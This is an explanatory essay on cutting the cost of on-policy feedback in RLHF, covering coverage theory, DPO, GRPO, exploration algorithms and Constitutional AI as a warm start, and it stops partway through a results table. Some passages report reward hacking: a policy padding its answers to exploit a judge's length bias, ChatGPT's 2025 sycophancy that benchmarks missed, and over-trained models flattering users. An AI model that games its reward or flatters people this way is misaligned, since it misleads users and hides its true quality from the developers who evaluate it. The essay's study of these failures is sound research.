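# Reducing the cost of on-policy feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback

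## What on-policy feedback is and what it costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which makes it write fluently but does not make it reliably do what a user asks. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "helpful" or "honest", but most people can look at two answers and say which is better. RLHF turns many such choices into a score and trains the model to write answers that score well. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the standard form of the method to 2017 and call it a key component in training the chat models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

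On-policy feedback consists of people's judgements of the current model's own answers. These judgements go out of date because training changes the model, which begins to write kinds of answers nobody has judged. The developer therefore has to repeatedly sample new answers and pay for new judgements. One way to need less on-policy feedback is to do part of the training before paying for it, so that the model already tends toward the preferred behaviour when sampling begins.

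### One prompt through the loop

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x.

Before using any feedback, developers usually train the pretrained model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example answers from people or a stronger model and train the policy to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). SFT needs no judgements of the policy's answers, but its training data never includes the policy's own mistakes, because the policy wrote none of the examples.

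For example, the prompt might be "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old." The policy writes two answers. One describes sunlight as a mixture of colours that bounce around differently in the air, and the other opens with Rayleigh scattering and an equation. A person picks the plain one. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer together make one record.

A second network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. It gives each answer a number R(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts a difference between two numbers into a probability:

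$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model initially scores the plain answer 1.2 and the technical one 0.4. The formula then gives the person's choice, the plain answer, a probability of σ(0.8), or about 69%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss, which pushes the scores apart. When the scores reach 1.8 and 0.2, the probability is 83% and the loss has fallen by about half, from 0.37 to 0.18. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 1.8 has no meaning on its own.

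At this point the person drops out. The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this would drag the policy far from the text on which the reward model learned, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the SFT model:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

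The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the whole term is called the KL penalty. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set β to 0.05 in their language-model experiments. At that setting, an answer that the current policy is 148 times as likely to write as the reference policy loses a quarter of a point, because the natural logarithm of 148 is about 5.

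Algorithms differ in how they decide that a score counts as high. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains another network to estimate the reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and measures each reward against the group's mean:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

Here r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each good answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each bad one about −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, although the developer has paid to generate eight answers. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement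 Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such groups degenerate, and much of the work they survey is meant to avoid generating them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips both the reward model and the sampling. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward is proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(R(x, y)/β). Solving for R gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from another. The policy's own log-ratios can therefore stand in for the reward. With y_w the preferred and y_l the rejected answer, the loss is

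$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO can train on a fixed set of preference pairs, which saves the compute and labeling needed to collect new ones. Because the pairs are fixed, basic DPO learns from answers that the policy may no longer generate.

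### Why judgements go stale

Data is on-policy if the current policy wrote it, and off-policy if it comes from an older checkpoint (a saved version of the model), another model or a person. Under this strict definition, a single update makes the previous batch off-policy. Gholipour and colleagues measure the gap as lag, where an answer from the policy of k updates ago has lag k. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a looser usage for preference data, in which answers are on-policy if they come from the current family of models. A developer who buys human labels can realistically expect to meet only the looser definition, since the labels arrive in weekly batches.

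An individual comparison stays mostly valid as the policy changes. Someone who preferred the plain explanation of the sky's color would presumably still prefer it a month later. But by then the policy no longer opens with Rayleigh scattering, and the reward model must compare two plain explanations for accuracy. The old comparison carries no information about that, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

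Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited preference labels on the starting policy's answers, training need not reach the best policy. The reward model learns the parameters that best fit human preferences on those answers, but other parameters would fit better once the policy has changed. Their argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems safe. In their toy problem, a policy picked points in a square, and a very small network learned the reward from points near the centre. As the policy moved outward, the network ranked pairs of the policy's choices less and less accurately, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell.

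That rise and fall is over-optimisation, or training past the point where a higher proxy score still means better answers. When the policy over-optimises by exploiting a particular flaw in the score, researchers call this reward hacking. The KL penalty, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as the most popular control as of 2026, slows the drift but doesn't make the score more accurate.

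Models often exploit a judge's preference for long answers. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with another language model scoring each answer against a written rubric. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. The score on a sample of HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 0.266 to 0.208 under that limit. Truncation may explain part of the fall, but a user with a reading limit would also have seen only part of each long answer. A length penalty, which they tried with a different judge, cut answers to less than half their length and slightly raised the score.

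A developer's tests can also miss over-optimisation. *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book recounts how ChatGPT became sycophantic in 2025. The new model did well on benchmarks, and ordinary testers preferred it. Expert testers thought it felt off, but no test before release measured sycophancy.

The obvious remedy is to collect new labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and training a much smaller policy. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, retrained the proxy reward model and trained the policy on it. In this small simulated setting, over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most variants the gains tailed off after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after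 the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives they tried, so old labels are still worth keeping alongside new ones.

### Three separate bills

A developer pays for on-policy feedback in three currencies, and a saving in one need not be a saving overall.

Human labels have the highest unit price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single piece of human preference data costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. In a modest run of 200 updates with 256 answers each, asking a person about every answer would take 51,200 judgements and cost roughly $50,000 to $500,000 at those prices. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) treats the reward model as a substitute for feedback that would cost too much to collect on every response.

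Collecting on-policy feedback takes time as well as money. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and might span six weeks. Teams discard a larger share of the early batches because the instructions still need adjusting, and they must book mathematics or programming work weeks ahead. If the training code is not ready when the labels arrive, the policy will have changed by the time the team uses them, and much of the purchase is wasted.

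Calls to a judge are far cheaper. The judge can be a general language model working from instructions, and Lambert puts the price of one such label below $0.01. *SeekJudge* (2026) lists $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens for GPT-5-mini, and $0.04 and $0.20 for a small open-weight model. At those prices, a call that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 would cost about a tenth of a cent with GPT-5-mini and about a hundredth of a cent with the small model. A trained reward model has no per-token fee, but somebody has to pay for its training labels and the hardware it runs on.

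However, some cheap judges train better policies than others. Liu and colleagues trained the same policy with the same rubric and prompts but different judges. The final HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model, so the worst judge produced about half the gain of the best. Combining two judges and ignoring answers on which they disagreed strongly raised the score to 0.364 but required twice as many calls. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, and that synthetic data is the reverse. Bias is arguably worse for on-policy training, because noise averages out over many answers, while the policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

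The remaining cost is generating rollouts. A rollout is one complete answer (or sequence of actions) that the policy produces during training. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four A40 graphics processors and found that generation took at least half of the training time. Above a certain batch size, generation time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that generation took a mean share of 64%, and *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training algorithms. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on ordinary workloads and 58% on longer chains of reasoning, and cite other groups' figures of 70% to over 90%.

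Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time and because, in the usual setup, the update waits for the slowest answer. In one *EfficientRollout* run, 99% of answers finished within 30 seconds, but the last took about 88. Generation's share of training time therefore depends heavily on answer length. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a pair of reasoning models for Cantonese, generation took only 37% and 23% of the time in a short first stage of reinforcement learning, but 81% and 87% in the second stage, which had long reasoning traces. Most of these measurements come from tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer with very little computation. Training on short conversational replies with a slow judge would probably divide the time differently.

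### A small budget

Suppose a developer has 4,000 prompts and wants comparisons for a reward model. A human comparison costs $1, a judge call costs $0.01, and an answer of 1,000 tokens costs $0.0002 at the small model's rate. In the simple plan, the developer samples two answers per prompt and has a person compare every pair. In the other plan, the developer samples sixteen answers per prompt, has a judge score them all, and sends people only the 1,000 pairs that look most informative.

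| | Unit price | Compare every pair | Screen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | $0.0002 | 8,000 ($1.60) | 64,000 ($12.80) |
| Judge calls | $0.01 | none | 64,000 ($640) |
| Human comparisons | $1 | 4,000 ($4,000) | 1,000 ($1,000) |
| Total | | $4,001.60 | $1,652.80 |

Screening cuts human labels by three quarters and total spending by 59%, while it multiplies generation by eight and creates a judge bill that did not exist before. Now let an AI labeller at $0.01 replace the people. The simple plan costs $41.60 and the screened plan $662.80, so a method that saved more than half the money has become sixteen times dearer. Nothing about the method changed, only the relative prices. (The table also takes for granted that 1,000 well-chosen comparisons teach the reward model as much as 4,000 ordinary ones, which an experiment would have to show.)

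Generation looks trivial in this budget because the answers are short, the model is small and training doesn't use sixteen long attempts at every problem for hundreds of steps. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, feedback is the trivial part. Computing rewards took 0.003 hours across the 150 steps of the first stage, while the second stage used 1,697 GPU hours, so a technique for saving labels would not have helped.

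### Preparing the model, and comparing fairly

Pre-alignment is any training toward preferred behaviour that takes place before online feedback begins. The resulting checkpoint, from which reinforcement learning starts, is called the warm start. The idea predates chatbots. Sun describes systems for Go and StarCraft that first imitate recorded games and then improve by reinforcement learning, because a system that starts by playing at random almost never wins and so almost never gets a useful signal. Language models face a milder form of this problem. Pre-alignment saves samples to the extent that it makes the policy likely enough to produce good answers when sampled, a property that theorists call coverage.

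Ordinary SFT counts as pre-alignment when its examples show the behaviour that the later reward favours. *RubricEM* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports by planning, searching, reviewing its evidence and only then answering. Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on complete sequences of these steps produced by a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro. The smaller model therefore did not have to discover the routine by trial and error, but the teacher's output cost money.

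Preparing a model can take much less compute than the reinforcement learning that follows. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, continued pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation together took 327 processor-hours, about a fifth of what the main reinforcement learning stage took. A second round of preparation as large as the first would save as much compute as it used if it shortened that stage by about 20%, but these figures don't show whether it would.

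Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the resources needed to first reach a given level of quality, and point out that a method which uses fewer resources but never reaches that level is not more efficient. A comparison of training with and without pre-alignment should therefore start from the same pretrained model and use the same prompts and judge. It should count the resources used for pre-alignment, including the teacher's tokens and any labels. It should also count failed runs, which added 775 processor-hours in *CantoneseLLM v2*. The quality measure has to differ from the training reward, or over-optimisation will be mistaken for progress. If pre-alignment uses a stronger model's answers, the training without it needs some equivalent access to that model, because otherwise the experiment measures the value of the teacher.

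Only 12 of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compare have reported gains in both the speed of generating rollouts and how much the model learns from them.

The point at which models are compared can also make a warm start appear to save more training than it does. When Jiang and colleagues trained 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models on a standard set of mathematics problems, the first pass through the data alone could account for around 80% of the final improvement. If a warm start mainly replaces that early stretch, the warm-started model will look far ahead at an early checkpoint, but the developer may still have to run most of the slower training that follows.

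## Why the starting model determines how many samples are needed

If the starting model almost never writes a good answer, the developer first pays for judgements of many bad ones. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) work out how much of this cost a better algorithm could avoid. They count requests for a reward separately from answers sampled from the model.

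### The coverage coefficient

Foster and colleagues measure the quality of a starting model by its coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

C is the largest ratio, across all prompts and answers, of an answer's probability under π* to its probability under π_ref, where π_ref is the starting policy and π* is the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward. For example, if π* writes an answer 10% of the time and π_ref writes it 0.05% of the time, the ratio for that answer is 200. A small C means good coverage. Informally, C is the number of answers one has to draw from the starting policy to get a high-reward one.

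Online DPO pays this price in labels. In each round it samples two answers from the current policy, obtains a judgement and refits the DPO loss to all the judgements so far. Theorists call this passive exploration, because nothing but the policy's own randomness ever produces a new kind of answer. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved a lower bound for it, which Foster and colleagues restate as

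$$T_{\text{data}} \gtrsim \min\left\{C,\; \exp\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

T_data is the number of judgements needed to come within a fixed distance of the optimum. R_max is the largest possible reward (the smallest being 0), β is the weight of the KL penalty, and ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". This is a worst-case result, meaning that online DPO needs this many judgements on some problems but may not on easier ones.

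The exponential term is an upper bound on C. Since π* is proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β), no answer can be more than exp(R_max/β) times as likely under π* as under π_ref. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the bound is about 485 million, so in practice C determines how many samples are needed. With β = 1, the bound is only 2.7, because the heavy penalty keeps the optimal policy so close to the starting one that there is little to learn.

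In their proof, Xie and colleagues use only two possible answers and a starting policy that gives the better one very little probability. With constant probability, online DPO then stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give these two values of β as roughly the best settings for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The scale of the rewards matters too, so these round counts are not predictions for InstructGPT. On-policy sampling does not help in this example because the judgements, though fresh, are all about the wrong answer.

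### One behaviour before and after pre-alignment

Suppose a preferred behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty when the evidence is thin, appears in 0.5% of a model's answers before pre-alignment and in 20% afterwards. If p is the fraction of answers that show the behaviour, the model must generate 1/p answers on average to produce it once. That number falls from 200 to 5. The chance that a group of 8 answers includes at least one example is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which rises from about 4% to 83%.

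With a reward of 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which no answer shows the behaviour. The developer would therefore generate about 204 answers for each useful group before pre-alignment, and fewer than 10 afterwards. More pre-alignment would not always reduce this number, because if the behaviour already appeared in 95% of answers, two thirds of the groups would consist entirely of successes and would also provide no learning signal.

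The coverage coefficient, C, gives nearly the same numbers. With this reward and β = 0.05, C rounds to 200 before pre-alignment and 5 afterwards.

This arithmetic treats many different answers as one behaviour. That is harmless if they all earn the same reward, because π* then makes each of them more likely by the same factor. But some admissions of uncertainty are appropriate, while others are just a reflex. Suppose only one in a hundred is appropriate and deserves the reward, and pre-alignment made both kinds more common by the same factor. The probability of sampling an appropriate admission is then 0.005% before pre-alignment and 0.2% after it. Even at 0.2%, a group of 8 samples contains one only 1.6% of the time.

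The warm start usually also becomes the new π_ref in the KL penalty, which changes the target as well as the starting point. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy shows the behaviour in 43% of answers if the reference shows it in 0.5%, and in 97% if the reference shows it in 20%. Part of the apparent gain from pre-alignment therefore comes from a smaller penalty. The two runs' penalised rewards can't be compared, because each run measures distance from a different model. The developer could keep the original model as the reference, but the penalty would then pull the policy back toward the original 0.5% rate. A new reference also increases the penalty for recovering any good behaviour that pre-alignment made rarer, which is one way pre-alignment affects what later rewards can reinforce.

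C describes only the beginning of training. As the policy improves, its own samples cover good answers better, which makes the next batch of judgements more informative. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for on-policy DPO with no exploration bonus, using a related measure of coverage. With a fixed set of the starting policy's answers, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε can grow as coverage times 1/ε². With fresh batches, coverage multiplies only a logarithm of the accuracy, though a separate term that doesn't contain coverage still grows as 1/ε².

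However, the theorem's guarantee holds only if the first batch exceeds a minimum size, which is proportional to the coverage coefficient. On this account, pre-alignment reduces the number of labels needed in the first batch, and ordinary on-policy training provides much of the remaining improvement. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more samples early, while coverage is poor, and again near the end, when precision matters.

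### Exploring on purpose

An algorithm can also look for unfamiliar answers deliberately. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

The answers ỹ_i come from the starting policy, and α sets the strength of the term. Minimising the term makes these answers less likely, which moves probability toward answers the starting policy rarely writes. This applies the principle of optimism, which treats an uncertain answer as if it were good. If the answer is good, the policy earns a high reward, and if not, the judgement corrects the mistake.

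With this change, the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers good answers. In Foster and colleagues' simplified setting, where a judge returns numerical rewards and d numbers describe each answer, XPO needs about d²/ε² labels for any value of C.

The main qualification is that the starting model determines the number of labels needed only if exploration is passive. But Foster and colleagues also prove that poor coverage still forces an algorithm to sample many answers. They construct a problem with one prompt and one hidden good answer, where every other answer earns no reward and provides no information about where to find the good one. An algorithm can either search through possible parameter settings, which takes exponentially many attempts when d is large, or draw from the starting policy until the answer appears, which takes about C draws. It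 can avoid both only by obtaining rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is impractical for language because there are far too many.

XPO's extra term also makes the loss non-convex, so a standard optimiser may stop short of the best solution. Foster and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can both use few labels and run in polynomial time if it gets all its judged answers by sampling directly from policies in the class they study. Changing the training loss alone therefore would not solve the problem.

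The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids this problem by doing extra computation when it samples. It first draws many pairs of answers from the starting model. For each pair, it computes how the two answers differ in their d features, and it requests rewards only if that difference is sufficiently unlike those already collected. The number of labelled pairs therefore stays bounded however many pairs it draws. In the next phase, it repeatedly fits a reward model, samples answers that the reward model scores highly, and obtains rewards for them. It samples these answers by rejection sampling, drawing from the starting model and keeping each draw with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. The algorithm ignores predictions that the labelled pairs don't determine accurately enough.

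The table leaves out constants, logarithms, R_max and, in the last column, further powers of β.

| Algorithm | Labels needed | Answers sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | at least about C in the worst case | about as many as labels |
| XPO | about d²/ε² | at least about C in the worst case |
| SpannerSampling | about d²/(βε) when ε ≤ β | at most about C times the square of the number of labels |

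SpannerSampling shows that few labels and polynomial running time are compatible, but it is not ready for practical use. The full bound on sampling also contains a factor of 1/β². Taken literally, the bound means that a run with 1,000 labels, β = 0.05 and C = 200 could sample 80 billion answers. At the earlier budget's $0.0002 per answer, generation would cost $16 million, compared with perhaps $1,000 for human labels. With C = 5, generation would cost $400,000. These are upper bounds and may be very loose, but the ratio between them shows that a warm start would save money on generation. It would also save money after training, because the finished policy relies on rejection sampling too and can need on the order of C draws per answer.

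### Comparisons that always come out the same way

People usually give comparisons rather than numerical rewards, which adds another difficulty. Suppose one answer has a true reward of 10, another 8 and a third 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worst answer beats the best about once in 22,000 comparisons and beats the second-best about once in 3,000. Telling the two good answers apart by comparing each with the bad one would take thousands of labels. When the two good answers are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, so a few dozen labels would usually be enough.

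XPO's guarantee has this weakness because one of the two answers in each comparison always comes from the starting model. Under pairwise feedback, the number of labels it needs grows exponentially with the reward range. Li and Yan illustrate the problem with three answers like those above. If the starting model writes each good answer less than about once in 11,000 times, sampling the opponent from that model can leave the policy short of the optimum for about 11,000 rounds. The guaranteed shortfall is only 0.01, with a probability of at least 1/64, so the example proves that the weakness exists but doesn't estimate ordinary losses. Li and Yan propose comparing the current policy with the previous one instead. Their bound grows only polynomially in every parameter, but one parameter is the number of possible answers, so the bound has little direct bearing on language.

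*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential dependence on R_max with an algorithm called SE-POPO, which divides training into about R_max intervals. In each interval, the current policy gives one answer and a fixed opponent policy gives the other, and an exploration bonus favours policies that might beat the opponent more often. The newly trained policy then becomes the opponent for the next interval. A policy that almost always beats a weak opponent must be better than it by some minimum amount, so the opponent improves step by step until comparisons with it become informative.

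The resulting bound on the number of comparisons grows as d·R_max⁷/ε². Doubling the reward range multiplies the bound by 128, which is steep, but an exponential bound would eventually grow much faster as the range increases. The theorem assumes a linear model of preferences, a very small β and a bounded KL divergence between the optimal and starting policies. It does not bound the computation needed to optimise the loss.

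Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. On held-out prompts, the win rate was 72.4% for DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a public chat benchmark with a different judge, the length-adjusted scores were 36.1, 38.2 and 40.1. These differences are small compared with the gap between needing an exponential and a polynomial number of samples, perhaps because the starting model already covered the answers the judge preferred. The team also dropped part of the exploration bonus because sampling new answers to compute its gradient was extremely slow on their hardware.

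Another of their experiments tests the choice of opponent more directly. The current model's win rate over the starting model rose from 87% after the second round to 91% after the third when both answers came from the current model, and to 89% when one came from the starting model.

### Why greedy methods do well anyway

Most developers run the RLHF loop without an exploration bonus, always training toward the current estimate of the reward. Theorists call this approach greedy, although the sampling is still random. It works well according to recent theory, even though the lower bound for online DPO suggests it should fail badly.

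The apparent contradiction depends partly on what one measures. Regret is the total shortfall from the optimum over all rounds of training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that KL-regularised regret, which scores the whole randomised policy including its KL penalty, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof uses the ceiling described earlier, which limits how many times more likely any candidate for the optimal policy can make an answer than the reference does. Random sampling therefore always has some chance of producing a useful answer.

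*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses a more lenient measure, temperature-zero regret, which is the reward lost by choosing the fitted reward model's top-ranked answer instead of the best one. The probabilities of all other answers do not count. By this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long online training runs. When the comparisons are collected in advance, expected regret shrinks exponentially as their number grows. Both results assume that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the best answer beats every alternative by a minimum margin.

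Both results still depend on coverage. In Kang's notation, the largest ratio between a trained policy and the reference is e^(2ηB), where η is 1/β and rewards run from −B to B. This equals exp(R_max/β). For pairwise comparisons, the bound on online regret contains the fourth power of this ratio. Regret eventually stops growing, but the bound may be larger than any regret a real training run could reach.

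Coverage matters in the offline result because a mistake about the best answer affects the average training loss only when that answer appears in a comparison. If each of the two answers in a pair has a 0.5% chance of being the best one, 1% of pairs contain it. With a 20% chance, 36% of pairs do.

Kang's simulation does not test poor coverage. The reference policy chooses uniformly among six possible answers, so the best answer starts with a 17% probability and C cannot exceed 6. Kang also selected a problem in which the best answer always leads by at least 0.27. Under these conditions, regret falls almost to zero well before the hundredth comparison at all three penalty strengths.

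With a language model, one must also find the top-ranked answer among all possible texts, and temperature-zero regret does not count the computation this takes. In practice, one samples several answers and takes the best, so coverage still affects how many samples are needed when the model is used. The greedy results are best read as explaining why simple methods work from a good starting model, which pre-alignment is meant to supply.

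### What the linear model leaves out

Foster and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues in their main theorem, study linear softmax policies:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle / \beta\big)$$

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d fixed numbers describing a prompt x and an answer y, and training adjusts only their weights θ. This is roughly like training only the last layer of a language model. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning behaves this way, but they call the extension to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question they leave open.

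Real training also changes the model's features, so behaviour learned on some prompts can transfer to others. A model that learns to admit uncertainty on medical questions, where it already did so fairly often, may begin to do so on legal questions, where it almost never did. The lower bound on sampling excludes such transfer because it uses a single prompt. It also excludes partial credit, because every wrong answer earns zero. Many preferred behaviours come in degrees, and a policy can improve gradually through mediocre answers without ever drawing an excellent one by luck. The theory therefore probably overstates how many more samples a poor starting model needs.

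Treating a whole answer as one choice also makes coverage look worse. If the optimal policy is at most twice as likely as the starting one to choose each token, the ratio of their probabilities for a 100-token answer can still reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Foster and colleagues give another algorithm, which explores one token at a time or in longer steps, such as the lemmas of a proof. Its running time depends on the ratio for a single step. The algorithm requires the optimal policy to be a linear softmax at every step, which is not guaranteed even if the policy is one over whole answers. The algorithm must also be able to return to a partly written answer and try a different continuation, which is easy with a language model.

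## Constitutional AI: self-revised answers before reinforcement learning

Anthropic tried this kind of preparation in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without asking people which answers were harmful. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had language models apply it. In a supervised stage, one model rewrote its own harmful answers and another learned from the rewrites. Reinforcement learning then continued from the second model, using AI judgements of harm.

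Bai and colleagues meant the supervised stage mainly as a warm start, shifting the model's answers to "reduce the need for exploration and the total length of training" in the reinforcement learning stage.

### One harmful request

The process began with a model that Anthropic had already trained by RLHF to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developer then adds an instruction to the conversation, asking the model to identify how its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The developer then asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In its new answer, the model advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk.

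The developer then deletes the first answer, the critique and both instructions. This leaves the user's request followed by the revised answer, which is an ordinary example for SFT. The developer can also repeat the process on this example, because it has the same form as the original exchange. Bai and colleagues did four rounds per request, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.

The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. A different model, the helpful one, had written these revisions, so the data was off-policy. To keep the new model useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

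People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful requests, and a language model wrote the rest. The helpful model revised its answer to each one four times, which produced 731,324 examples. Two answers to each of 135,296 ordinary requests added 270,592, for a total of about a million. Nobody had to judge these answers, but the helpful model had to write about 1.6 million texts for the harmful requests, nine for each (a first answer, four critiques and four revisions).

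Much of that writing may have been unnecessary. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones improved the answer only slightly. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, leaving them out did not noticeably change how harmless the revisions were. A single direct revision would have taken two texts per request instead of nine. However, a reward model trained on human labels scored each further revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable as they rise.

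Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores either. Bai and colleagues still valued the variety because they expected more diverse answers to help exploration during reinforcement learning, but they didn't measure that effect.

### AI labels for harm, human labels for helpfulness

For the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A separate pretrained model, acting as the judge, read the conversation, the answers marked A and B, and a principle such as one asking which answer is less harmful. Bai and colleagues took the probabilities that the judge gave to "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to one. These became soft labels for the reward model. If p is the judge's probability for answer A and Δ is A's score minus B's, the usual loss for such labels is

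$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

A hard label sets p to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the two scores move further apart. With a soft label of p = 0.7, the loss is smallest when the score difference Δ is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so an uncertain judgement produces only a modest difference in reward. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones.

In a variant, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Its probabilities were then nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the trained policy gave more extreme answers.

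The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. At the price of $1 per comparison used earlier, human labels for the harmlessness comparisons would have cost about $183,000. The method still depended heavily on people, because the model that wrote the revisions had also been trained on human helpfulness labels.

A warm start can also make such comparisons more informative. Suppose only 5% of a model's answers to harmful requests are harmless. Then fewer than one pair in ten contains both a harmless answer and a harmful one, and most pairs contain two harmful answers. If half the answers are harmless, half the pairs contain one of each.

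Bai and colleagues generated the pairs of answers with the fine-tuned model and also started reinforcement learning from it. They suspected that this helped, since the reward model would have learned from answers like those the policy wrote early in training. But they collected the comparisons only once, and left it to future work to update them as the policy changed. Training could over-optimise the policy, and some over-trained versions responded too harshly to harmful requests or told most of the people making them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

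### Results, and the missing experiment

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better answer at each turn. To measure progress, Bai and colleagues converted 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Only the differences between these scores matter. The main comparison was between three models, each with 52 billion parameters.

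| Model | Where reinforcement learning started | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful RLHF | Pretrained model | People | None |
| Helpful and harmless RLHF | Pretrained model | People | People |
| Constitutional AI | Model fine-tuned on revisions | People | AI |

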